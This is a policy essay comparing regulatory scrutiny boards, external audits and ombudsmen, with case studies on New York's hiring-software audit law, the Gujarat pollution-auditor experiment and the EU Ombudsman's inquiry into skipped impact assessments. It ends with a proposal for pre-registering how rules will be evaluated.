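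The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) says it comments on the assessment and the evidence, not on the policy. Under rules introduced in 2023, it gives an options assessment a green or red rating based on the case for acting, the range of options and the reasons for preferring one of them. It separately grades the scorecard, which summarises the expected effects, and the plan for monitoring and evaluation, on a scale from "good" to "very weak". The committee's *RPC opinions and ratings explained* defines even "weak" analysis as inadequate support for a decision, but a weak scorecard does not change a green rating to red.

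An assessment of the hiring-software rule could therefore pass with a doubtful figure for wrongful rejections. Under the previous system, the rating of a final assessment depended partly on the estimated yearly cost to business. The 2023 reform dropped the check on this important figure so that the committee could examine the options while ministers could still change their minds.

If a draft assessment would fail, the committee usually sends the department an Initial Review Notice, which lists the problems and gives the department a chance to revise. A department that has already published its assessment gets a red rating without that chance. A red rating is public and embarrassing, but the minister can still proceed.

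The EU's board has more power to delay a proposal. It can give a positive opinion, with or without reservations, or a negative one, which forces the department to revise and resubmit. But a proposal can still go ahead after two negative opinions. Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels think tank, notes that this happened with the directive on corporate due diligence, which makes large companies look for human-rights and environmental harm in their supply chains.

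| Board | Who chooses its members | What a bad result does | Who can proceed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | The Commission, from its own officials and outside experts | Forces the department to revise and resubmit | The responsible vice-president, after two negative opinions |
| UK Regulatory Policy Committee | The government, through open competition | Gives the department a chance to revise, then a public red rating | The minister |
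| Swedish Better Regulation Council | The government | Puts the criticism on the public record | The regulator |
| US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) | The president appoints its head, with the Senate's consent | Can send the rule back to the agency | The president, who settles disputes |

OIRA is the most powerful of the four and the least independent. It reviews the rule as well as the analysis, so it can press an agency to change the policy, but it works for a president who has policies to promote. It also publishes the official figures for savings from deregulation. These leave out lost benefits, and no outside board reviews them before publication.

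The other boards also depend on the governments they check. In 2024–25, Britain's Department for Business and Trade funded the Regulatory Policy Committee and employed its 15 staff, whose head reported to one of the department's directors. The eight committee members come from business and academia and work part-time. From October 2024, the chair earned £650 a day for 130 days a year and the others £500 a day for 78 days. The committee cost about £1.5 million to run, or about £20,000 for each of the 77 submissions it received. Despite this dependence, the committee gave a red rating to the department's assessment of the Employment Rights Bill.

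The European Commission pays the members of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. Commission vice-president Maroš Šefčovič defended this arrangement in *EVP Šefčovič remarks at the RSB Conference*, calling the Board independent yet "at arm's length" from the political centre, in line with OECD recommendations. But an OECD speaker told Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee that there was no clear empirical answer on where in government scrutiny should sit, according to the minutes of *RPC meeting 13 May 2024* (2024).

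### The latest grades

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments under the 2023 rules. The committee rated 70 percent green at first submission and 95 percent after revision, leaving six rated red.

The committee also graded 20 percent of the scorecards, or about 24, as weak or very weak. Even if all six red-rated assessments were among them, about 18 assessments passed with a summary of effects that the committee considered inadequate for a decision. A green rating is therefore poor evidence that the estimates of costs and benefits are right.

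The share of first submissions that the committee found unfit varied widely by department. It was 60 percent for the housing ministry and 50 percent for the Home Office, but about one in seven for the transport department. Some of these percentages may be based on as few as five submissions, the minimum for a department to be included in the comparison.

The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) shows that the council issued a record 252 opinions in 2025 and found only 41 percent of regulators' assessments acceptable, down from around 60 percent in recent years. The council hopes to improve results by seeing assessments earlier and asking regulators to resubmit deficient ones, which would make the Swedish system more like the British and EU ones.

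According to a 2023 European Commission document cited by Bruegel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave negative opinions on about 40 percent of the impact assessments it received. The document also indicated that only 40 percent of assessments estimated costs fully and that fewer quantified the benefits. OIRA publishes no comparable quality grade.

These percentages cannot be used to rank the countries, because each board sets its own pass mark and the boards review different material. The EU board expects a full impact assessment, while the British committee often sees an early comparison of options.

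### Better analysis or better answers to the board

The British committee initially failed 23 submissions in 2024–25, and 20 of them passed after revision. The committee believes this demonstrates the value of independent scrutiny. The results show that departments respond to criticism. But the committee told them what was wrong and then graded the corrections, so some departments may have learned only how to satisfy it.

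Suppose a board objects that the assessment of the hiring-software rule does not justify its baseline of 20,000 wrongful rejections a year. Officials could investigate, discover that the software is improving without the rule, and lower the baseline to 16,000. The net benefit would then fall from €10 million to zero, and they might drop the rule. Or they could add two pages defending the original baseline and keep the €10 million estimate. Either response could pass the board's review, and officials whose minister wants the rule have an obvious reason to prefer the second.

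Researchers could tell these responses apart by comparing the drafts. They could count how often the baseline, the net benefit or the preferred option changed after a board's criticism, and ask outside graders to score both versions without knowing which came first. The British pass rates provide neither comparison. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) tracks average quality from the first submission to the second, and then to the version that goes to other Commission departments for comment. These quality scores are more informative than a pass rate, but they don't show whether the forecasts became more accurate.

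The first drafts of British impact assessments have shown no lasting improvement, which suggests that departments have not learned lasting lessons from board review. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) considered 64 percent of first drafts fit for purpose in 2018–19, 82 percent in 2020–21, 59 percent in 2023–24 and 70 percent the next year. The committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) uses 174 impact assessments to compare the period before April 2022 with the period since April 2024.

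| Part of the assessment | Good or satisfactory before April 2022 | Good or satisfactory since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale and options | 84% | 71% |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 90% | 76% |
| Wider impacts | 75% | 59% |
| Monitoring and evaluation plans | 63% | 71% |

The analysis might have worsened even more without scrutiny, so this decline doesn't prove that scrutiny failed. The committee's standards may also have shifted as its members changed, and after the 2024 election the new government wanted to legislate quickly. The same doubts apply to the decline in Sweden. To measure a board's effect, researchers would need similar assessments that no board had checked.

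Scott Farrow's study of American health and safety rules comes closer to testing whether review improves the substance of rules. Farrow found that rules did not become more cost-effective between proposal and adoption, a period that normally includes a second White House review. This suggests that review has a limited effect at the final stage, but the study can't capture changes that agencies made before publishing a proposal, or bad ideas they never submitted.

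Individual cases show that a board can identify real problems without getting them fixed. Bruegel describes the Board's warnings about the due diligence directive and a related directive on sustainability reporting. The Board criticised the thin analysis of effects on smaller companies, the mismatched size thresholds and the possible clash with international reporting standards. In 2025, after complaints from business, the Commission proposed exempting smaller companies, aligning the thresholds and simplifying the standard. The Board had anticipated the dispute, but the Commission's change of mind does not show whether the original rules cost too much.

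### Whether higher grades mean better forecasts

A board grades a forecast of a rule's costs and benefits years before anyone can know the result. To test whether its grades predict accuracy, researchers would have to compare them with later measurements of those costs and benefits. Lutter could find such measurements for only five U.S. federal rules.

If the correlation between grades and accuracy were 0.3, which would be modest but useful, a study would need about 85 rules to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. British departments sent the committee seven post-implementation reviews in 2024–25. At that rate, collecting 85 would take 12 years, even if every review measured its rule's effects well and the committee had graded every original assessment.

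The correlation may not be strong. In medicine, industry-funded studies reported better results than others even after researchers controlled for standard measures of quality. Similarly, a regulator can follow every step of the method and still choose a convenient baseline. Departments that write good assessments may also neglect to check them later. The British transport department had the best first-submission record in the 2026 comparison, but in April 2025 it was responsible for over 40 percent of the country's overdue reviews.

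International rankings do not settle whether review boards improve forecasts either. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Why the RPC matters for the UK's international reputation for inward investment* (2026) says that the OECD ranks Britain second of 36 countries for its impact assessments of primary legislation, and credits the committee with part of the score. The score includes marks for oversight and quality control, so a country can score well because it has a board, even if the board does not make its forecasts more accurate.

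A board's opinion may still be useful to people outside government. The Regulatory Policy Committee has described three court cases that show how its opinions can matter when judges review a policy. Members of Parliament can also use an opinion to question a minister, if it arrives in time.

Bills and regulations often reach Parliament without a required assessment and opinion. In 2024–25, the committee published 11 statements about such cases, including major bills on employment, renting, planning and mental health. The committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025) records an even longer delay. Parliament passed that bill in April 2025, but the committee could not send its opinion to the department until December, and the public first saw the assessment in January 2026.

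### The Commission's 2026 reform

In April 2026, the European Commission changed which proposals go to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board and what the Board can do with them. The changes took effect immediately, but the Commission is introducing them gradually while it rewrites its guidelines.

| Type of proposal | Evidence the Commission promises | What the Board does |
|---|---|---|
| Major new laws and revisions | Full impact assessment | Gives an opinion, which can be negative |
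| Targeted changes | A more limited assessment | Recommends improvements |
| Urgent proposals with significant effects | An impact assessment "where feasible" | Recommends improvements within the time available |
| Acutely urgent proposals with a derogation | A staff analysis, at the latest three months after the proposal | Has no guaranteed role |

A change counts as targeted if it aims to make a law more effective or efficient without significantly altering its objectives. The European Commission argues that the new category will bring the Board proposals it does not currently see and improve the evidence behind them. Departments must take the recommendations into account, and the Commission says it will communicate them transparently. The Commission also wants assessments to focus on the most important effects, which could help if officials now spend time on sections nobody uses. Bruegel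 reports that assessments often run to hundreds of pages.

The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno argues in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the reform weakens scrutiny. The Commission decides for itself whether a proposal is major or targeted, so it can avoid a full opinion by describing a substantial change as an improvement in efficiency. His example is the 2025 package on corporate sustainability, which the Commission presented as simplification although the package greatly reduced the number of companies covered.

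Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose the Commission makes 100 proposals a year and the Board now gives an opinion on 60 of them, roughly the recent share with an impact assessment. If the reform leads to 40 opinions and 35 sets of recommendations, the Board will examine 15 more proposals than before, but 20 fewer will face a possible negative opinion.

The Board is losing less than Alemanno implies by contrasting the recommendations with a "binding opinion", since the due diligence directive went ahead after two negative opinions. But a negative opinion does force officials to do more work and resubmit, whereas a department in a hurry can acknowledge the criticism in a recommendation and move on.

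Alemanno's more serious objection is that the Board can't review the Commission's decision to treat a proposal as urgent. The Board may comment only on the evidence for the proposal. In the most extreme cases, the commissioner responsible for better regulation can grant a derogation. One of the Commission's criteria for urgency is a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which a government can create itself by announcing a deadline.

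The Commission answers that it will distinguish real urgency from "routine expediency", document each derogation, and explain it when it publishes the proposal. This is better than leaving the reasons vague because it gives critics something to challenge, but outsiders see the explanation only once the proposal is public and the Commission is committed to it. Teresa Anjinho (2026), in *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation*, discussed urgent decision-making with a committee of the European Parliament as European Ombudsman.

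The 2025 amendments to the AI Act show how much depends on classification. Under the new system, the Commission would choose how to classify them, and the Board would have no say. The Commission called them technical, so it could treat them as targeted, and the Board would recommend improvements. In fact, they received no scrutiny. The Commission could also treat them as urgent because of the August 2026 deadline, since legal deadlines are another criterion for urgency, and prepare an impact assessment only if it considered one feasible. Or it could treat the end of the literacy duty and the delay to the high-risk rules as a major revision and ask for a full opinion.

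### Proposals for stronger boards

Criticism of the reform comes from more than one political direction. Alemanno worries about environmental and social protections. In *Speed Over Substance*, written for a network of free-market think tanks, Saravakos (2026) wants the Board to have more staff, more independence and the power to make binding judgments on quality.

Giving the Board binding power would have delayed the due diligence directive until its assessment improved. But it would also let unelected experts block a proposal that elected politicians might have good reasons to support despite poor evidence, such as a response to a new danger. It would also strengthen the incentive to write whatever the Board wants to read. Most importantly, it would not have affected the AI Act amendments, because the Commission never sent the Board an assessment of them.

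A more useful first step would be to let the Board publish a quick opinion whenever the Commission claims that a proposal is urgent or makes only targeted changes. The Commission could still go ahead, so a real emergency would not have to wait. But legislators would know from the start whether the Board accepted the reason for skipping the usual analysis.

In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) propose that British ministers set up a Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government, with an outside chair. A central body should get ministers' attention more easily than a committee whose staff work for one department. The Regulatory Policy Committee has complained publicly about overdue reviews for years, and Gibson still counted 40 in November 2026.

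But Kingman and Vadera mainly aim to reduce the cost of regulation. They want the government to measure all regulatory costs and at least hold the total flat over the current Parliament. A reviewer with that target would have more reason to challenge a department for underestimating costs than for underestimating benefits. OIRA's accounts of savings illustrate the danger. If the new body also graded assessments, it would need a separate duty to treat errors in both directions equally.

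A board attached to a legislature would not depend on the ministers or commissioners whose proposals it examined. It could also check changes legislators make, which no board inside the executive now does. The AI literacy duty shows the need for such checks, because the Parliament and the Council added it without an impact assessment, and the Commission later attributed over half of its projected savings for business to removing the duty.

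The European Parliament already has researchers who grade the Commission's impact assessments. They can advise legislators, but they can't make the Commission produce an assessment it has decided to skip. A stronger legislative board could have a right to see the calculations behind each assessment and a guaranteed period to examine them before a vote.

Bruegel suggests that the EU institutions share a mechanism for assessing amendments, using the same method as the original impact assessment. Under the Commission's plan, the institutions would agree on what counts as a substantial amendment, and whichever institution proposed one would estimate its effects. The plan would fill a gap, but it would also extend self-assessment to the Parliament and the Council. Bruegel's mechanism would at least make the estimates comparable with the original ones.

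A legislative board has its own weaknesses. Negotiators often settle amendments late, leaving little time for analysis. The board would rely on the executive for much of its data. Where one party controls both the government and the legislature, as is usual in Britain, that party could also appoint a friendly board or cut its budget. Fixed terms and cross-party appointments would reduce that risk.

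Whichever institution it belongs to, a board could, without more power, keep a public record of the hundreds of forecasts it sees and add each outcome when a department reviews the rule. Bruegel has proposed one or more centres of analytical expertise to maintain the evidence for each policy area, and these could support the work. After some years, a board could tell a department how far similar forecasts had missed, instead of judging only whether the latest one was well argued.

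### What a board would need to judge an AI rule

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board could see without AI specialists that the AI Act's first assessment failed to explain its cost figures or its choice of high-risk systems, but it would have needed specialists to judge whether the figures were plausible. A general economist, for example, has little basis for judging what share of AI applications would be high-risk.

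Estimating the baseline also requires expertise. ChatGPT's responses in conversations about self-harm improved greatly within a few months in 2025. Someone who followed such products closely might have warned a regulator not to assume that the problem would stay constant for five years. A board examining the hiring-software rule would need people who had tested such software and could judge whether a €4,000 test would find the faults and whether developers were likely to fix them without the rule.

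A review board would also need a statistician who understood how incident reports and user numbers can mislead. Before the rule took effect, that person could ask what data would later show whether harmful errors had fallen or only reports of them. This advice would matter most for the assessment's monitoring plan, but in Britain a weak plan doesn't affect the green or red rating.

Knowledge of standards and testing would have been especially valuable for the AI Act, because missing standards were a main reason its high-risk rules were delayed. In 2025, Scotland's Regulatory Review Group brought in observers from the British Standards Institution, the national accreditation service and the competition authority. People with such backgrounds could have questioned whether European standards bodies would meet their deadline and whether there would be enough qualified assessors. However, standards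 and accreditation bodies have a financial interest, since they earn money when rules rely on their services.

Few boards could employ all these specialists permanently. The British committee's members have about a day and a half a week for submissions from 15 departments and other bodies. One alternative is a specialist panel, which Britain already has for cost-benefit analysis in financial regulation. Members of the Regulatory Policy Committee have discussed that panel's remit and independence, and whether they could learn from how it operates (minutes, *RPC meeting 10 November 2025*, 2025).

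Independence would be especially hard for a panel reviewing AI rules, because many of the people who best understand the technology work for the companies a rule would affect, own shares in them or hope to work for them. Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave the panel unable to check the companies' cost claims. It would be better to require members to declare their interests, keep those with a direct stake out of the grading, and include experts who have worked with people harmed by AI systems. The panel could then publish the assumptions it disputed, along with the values it considered reasonable for them, so that readers could recalculate the net benefit.

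## External audits and ombudsmen

A review board can judge only what a department sends it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had no say on the 2025 amendments to the AI Act because the Commission never sent it an assessment. An external audit doesn't depend on a submission. Auditors from outside the regulator's chain of command can read its files, interview its staff, repeat its checks and report the results to a legislature. Audits also tend to take place after a rule has taken effect, so auditors can examine what the regulator did as well as what it predicted.

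Auditors usually have to accept the aims of a policy. Britain's National Audit Act 1983 gives the National Audit Office the right to see departments' documents but bars it from questioning the merits of their policy objectives. An auditor of the invented rule on hiring software could ask whether the yearly test finds faulty software, but not whether the government should be trying to prevent wrongful rejections. Auditors also can't normally force a regulator to change anything, so they make recommendations and rely on legislators, courts and the press to apply pressure.

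An ombudsman has similar access to files but investigates complaints of maladministration. The ombudsman mainly examines whether an institution followed its own rules and treated people fairly, which may have little to do with whether its policy worked.

### New York's law on hiring software

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a real law much like the invented one, took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

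The test compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose it recommends 40 percent of male applicants for interview and 30 percent of female applicants. The impact ratio for women is then 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation. But the New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software scores 0.5 complies by publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

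Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

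This freedom makes compliance very hard to measure, as Wright and colleagues (2024) found in *Null Compliance*. About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The missing reports don't prove that 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent the notice by email, put the report where the students couldn't find it, or tested their software and withheld the results. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer owed one.

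Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the software treats groups fairly, but employers with worse results also have a good reason not to publish, because one violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500 and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find as of November 2024 and found only 44.

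The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would "continue to maintain a culture of compliance" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources to fill the gap. The agency was therefore in a poor position to know whether a culture of compliance existed.

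### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits state and local government and does not answer to the city's mayor, published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency received two complaints about hiring software in that period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and trying to report violations. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that three of their 12 calls were routed correctly. Operators sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the fullest of these accounts, that most of the calls never appeared in the city's records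 as complaints about hiring software. They work for a consultancy that sells audits of AI systems, so they have an interest in strict enforcement.

Twelve calls are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If nine were misrouted, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 95 percent. Even 43 percent would be a serious fault in a system that relies on complaints. Misrouting can't fully explain the low number of complaints, though. If only a quarter got through, two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts in two years, which is still very few. Many applicants probably never learned that software had assessed them, or that they could complain.

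The auditors also repeated the agency's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The agency had identified one problem, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the independence of the people who did them, and whether the employer had posted the results properly.

The 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated, and one company could account for several. They also can't be used to estimate how many New York employers break the law, because the agency picked the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. The sample therefore left out employers that had published nothing, like most of those the students checked.

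The comparison is still strong evidence against the agency's review, because both sides looked at the same companies. It is weaker evidence of bias, because incompetence alone could make a regulator's record look better than it is and mislead the public in the same way. Reviewers who lack expertise tend to miss problems rather than invent them. According to DLA Piper, the agency did not use its "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

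In its reply, the agency said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because it lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, and more use of the technology office's expertise. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, which leaves its statement about widespread non-compliance untested.

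Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the agency no powers to investigate proactively, but the auditors concluded that the law permits proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely tried it. Even without special powers, the agency could have read audits that employers had already put online.

The agency has since changed a good deal. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists automated decision-making among the agency's priorities. The audit may have contributed to these changes, but the city also has a new mayor, who expanded the agency's work on many other subjects.

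The audit did not examine whether the law had reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that outsiders can't find out, because they don't know which employers use the software or how the results have changed over time. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. That study could supply useful data, but measuring the 2021 law's effect would still require a comparison with what would have happened without it.

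### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the New York law, the employer hires the auditor who tests its software. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer, but still depends on it for the fee and perhaps for next year's work. A field experiment on industrial pollution in India shows how much this dependence can matter.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure emissions. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees, renew their certification every two years and stop auditing a factory after three years in a row. Yet factories could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, which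 they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them, 233 according to the research funder 3ie, to a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
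- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also did back-checks on a sample of these factories to compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. Under the old system, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking suspicious.

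Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points. The result held when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors, some of whom worked under both systems at once, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut it most. Duflo and colleagues think the factories did this because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

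The experiment tested the four features as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The result also comes from pollution audits of companies in a single state, not audits of a regulator.

The conflict of interest is similar, though, when a regulator commissions a review of its own rule. The European Commission, for example, chooses and pays the consultants who evaluate its laws. By contrast, the agency in New York did not choose the state's auditors and could not dismiss them. If the Gujarat result applies to reviews of regulation, governments should focus more on who appoints an evaluator than on the evaluator's qualifications, since qualified auditors there filed false reports until their incentives changed.

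Back-checks would also suit many audits of regulators. Suppose an AI regulator has inspected 40 systems and passed them all, but missed a serious fault in eight. An auditor re-examines ten of the 40, chosen at random. The chance that the ten include at least one of the faulty systems is

1 − (32/40 × 31/39 × … × 23/31) ≈ 0.92

The auditor would therefore probably discover that the inspections were unreliable, if they could recognise the faults. If the regulator had missed a fault in only one system, the auditor would have a 25 percent chance of finding it. Checking a small sample can expose careless inspections, but it can't establish that every system is safe.

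Having a second team repeat the measurement works less well for a rule's effects than for a chimney's emissions, because no team can measure what would have happened without the rule. An auditor can still check whether the regulator used a sensible method to estimate that, and whether it ignored evidence for a different answer.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into urgent EU laws

The European Ombudsman's investigation of how the Commission skips impact assessments shows that access to files can reveal how decisions were made even when no review board saw them. Civil society groups had complained about three sets of proposals, none of which was the AI Act amendment. The Commission proposed that amendment in the same month that the Ombudsman made her recommendation.

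The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) describes what her staff found when they inspected the Commission's documents.

| Proposal | Why the Commission called it urgent | Record of the decision to skip an assessment | Publication of the supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laws against migrant smuggling (November 2023) | Smugglers' changing methods and rising migration | None provided | After the three-month deadline |
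| Looser environmental conditions for farmers (March 2024) | Widespread protests by farmers | None provided | More than nine months after the proposal |
| Changes to the due diligence directive (February 2025) | Competitiveness, and duties that would soon apply | One email, with no reason given | With the proposal |

The Commission argued that by approving each proposal, its political leaders had implicitly approved skipping the assessment. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission needs some freedom to act quickly. But because of the missing records, she could not establish whether it had followed its own procedure for derogations. She also objected that it defined urgency so broadly that its leaders could call almost any situation urgent. In the due diligence case, the Commission's own documents described simplification as a "priority", which she did not consider the same as urgent. The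 Commission had also given its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on that proposal. She found that these failings together amounted to maladministration.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission maintained that its rules on impact assessment are not legally binding and that it had objective reasons to hurry. A full assessment takes more than a year on average, and a public consultation normally takes 12 weeks. The argument about urgency is fair for the farm proposal, which became law within two months.

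The Commission also noted, correctly, that the Ombudsman had criticised its procedure, not its evidence. She had said that it was not for her to assess the evidence, and that the Parliament and the Council should decide whether they had enough. The Commission went further and argued that, because legislators had adopted the proposals or were close to doing so, they must have found the evidence sufficient.

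The Commission's inference is weak, because legislators can pass a law for political reasons despite poor evidence. In the farm case, they adopted the law seven months before the Commission published the document that was supposed to set out the evidence. In the smuggling case, the complainants pointed out that the Parliament had considered it necessary to produce its own substitute impact assessments.

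In the same reply, the Commission made promises about recording and explaining derogations, which it repeated in its April 2026 reform. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the reply as constructive overall, but doubted that the promises were specific enough.

One of her doubts came from the files. The Commission had promised to record derogation requests from its departments, but in the cases she examined, the instruction to skip the assessment had come from above them, and the Commission's reply contained no specific measure for that. The complainants also noted that the commissioner who grants derogations may be responsible for the proposal that needs one, and that the rules name nobody else to decide in that case.

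The inquiry produced promises of better records, but it came too late to affect the farm law, which had been in force for about 18 months when the Ombudsman made her recommendation. She can't annul a law or order an impact assessment. She will check whether the promises are kept, both through future complaints and once the Commission has finished revising its rules.

Her findings can't simply be applied to the AI Act amendments. The Commission defended skipping that assessment mainly by calling the changes technical, and it published its staff analysis with the proposal. Someone with access to the files would have to check whether it recorded the decision properly.

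The Ombudsman has looked at other parts of the AI Act. In October 2026, she closed an inquiry into the energy consumption of general-purpose AI models and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the law's objectives for collecting such data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The following month, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) called for more openness in how the bodies that write the AI standards work. Delays to those standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so the bodies' records could help explain why the original timetable failed.

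### National audit offices

National audit offices are better placed than ombudsmen to judge whether a rule is achieving its aims, because they examine results as well as procedure. They also have permanent staff and regular contact with legislators. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has already reviewed agencies' economic analyses and found that most of those it examined did not calculate net benefits.

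Public auditors' best-known reports on AI have dealt with subjects other than its regulation. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examined how the Commission had promoted and coordinated investment in AI. The UK National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) studied how public bodies were using the technology. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office reported on federal agencies' uses of AI and whether their inventories of those uses were complete. Such work builds expertise, but how well a government uses AI doesn't show how well it regulates it.

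An audit office could learn from New York without waiting for data on outcomes. It could submit test complaints to the authorities that enforce the AI Act, or sample companies that had declared their systems exempt from the high-risk rules and check whether the authorities had judged them correctly. It could also trace the €1,000 estimate for the AI literacy duty back to the staff who chose it. A review board could ask the Commission to justify that figure, but an auditor could read the emails and earlier drafts to see whether staff had considered other figures.

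### Auditing what a government keeps secret

The auditors in New York could repeat the agency's review partly because the law had made the bias audits public. Governments keep much more of their work on advanced AI secret. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose how the framework works.

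Some secrecy is justified. Published test questions about weapons could help people who want to build them, and developers could train their models to pass. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. But the government could say how many models it had tested, how long the tests took, how often it had asked for a delay, and who made the decision, without revealing the content of any test. Without this information, outsiders can't check a claim that the framework has made AI safer, or a company's claim that it causes needless delay.

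External auditors can help because they can examine records without making them public. Auditors with security clearance could read the test results, repeat a random sample of the tests, and publish a report that left out the dangerous details. For example, they could say that the government had missed serious problems in two of the ten models they re-examined, without describing the problems.

The government can still obstruct such an audit. Federal law (section 716 of title 31 of the US Code) lets GAO sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the director of OMB can also block a lawsuit over certain internal deliberations and law-enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. A framework that tests AI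 models for national-security risks might fall partly under these exceptions. Some of the records may also belong to the AI companies, which take part voluntarily and could refuse to share more than they had agreed to.

Legislators could reduce these problems by settling the auditor's access when they create or fund a testing programme. They could require the agency to keep a written record of each test and decision, make companies' participation conditional on letting the auditor see the same data as the agency, and have the auditor report in secret to a committee when a public report would be dangerous. The committee would also need to choose the auditor itself, because outsiders could not repeat the work to check whether a friendly auditor had missed something.

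## Pre-registering how a rule will be judged

Even an auditor with full access to a regulator's files may struggle to tell whether officials chose their measure of success before or after they saw the results. Pre-registration removes that doubt because the regulator publishes a dated plan for judging a rule before anyone knows its results, and later reports its findings against the plan.

### What the regulator would publish

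The plan would name one main outcome, such as the number of qualified applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects, and the data used to measure it. It would also name the comparison group used to estimate what would have happened without the rule. It needs to describe the analysis in detail, because analysts can get very different answers from the same data by changing how they treat missing records or which cases they leave out. The British government guidance *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink, 2026) recommends a plan that a third party could carry out without help.

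The regulator would then set one threshold for success and another for failure. Without the second, it could call every disappointing result inconclusive. Finally, it would give the date of the report, name the analyst, and promise to publish the findings whatever they are. The analyst could still look for effects nobody had expected, but would have to label them exploratory, meaning they usually need confirmation from another study.

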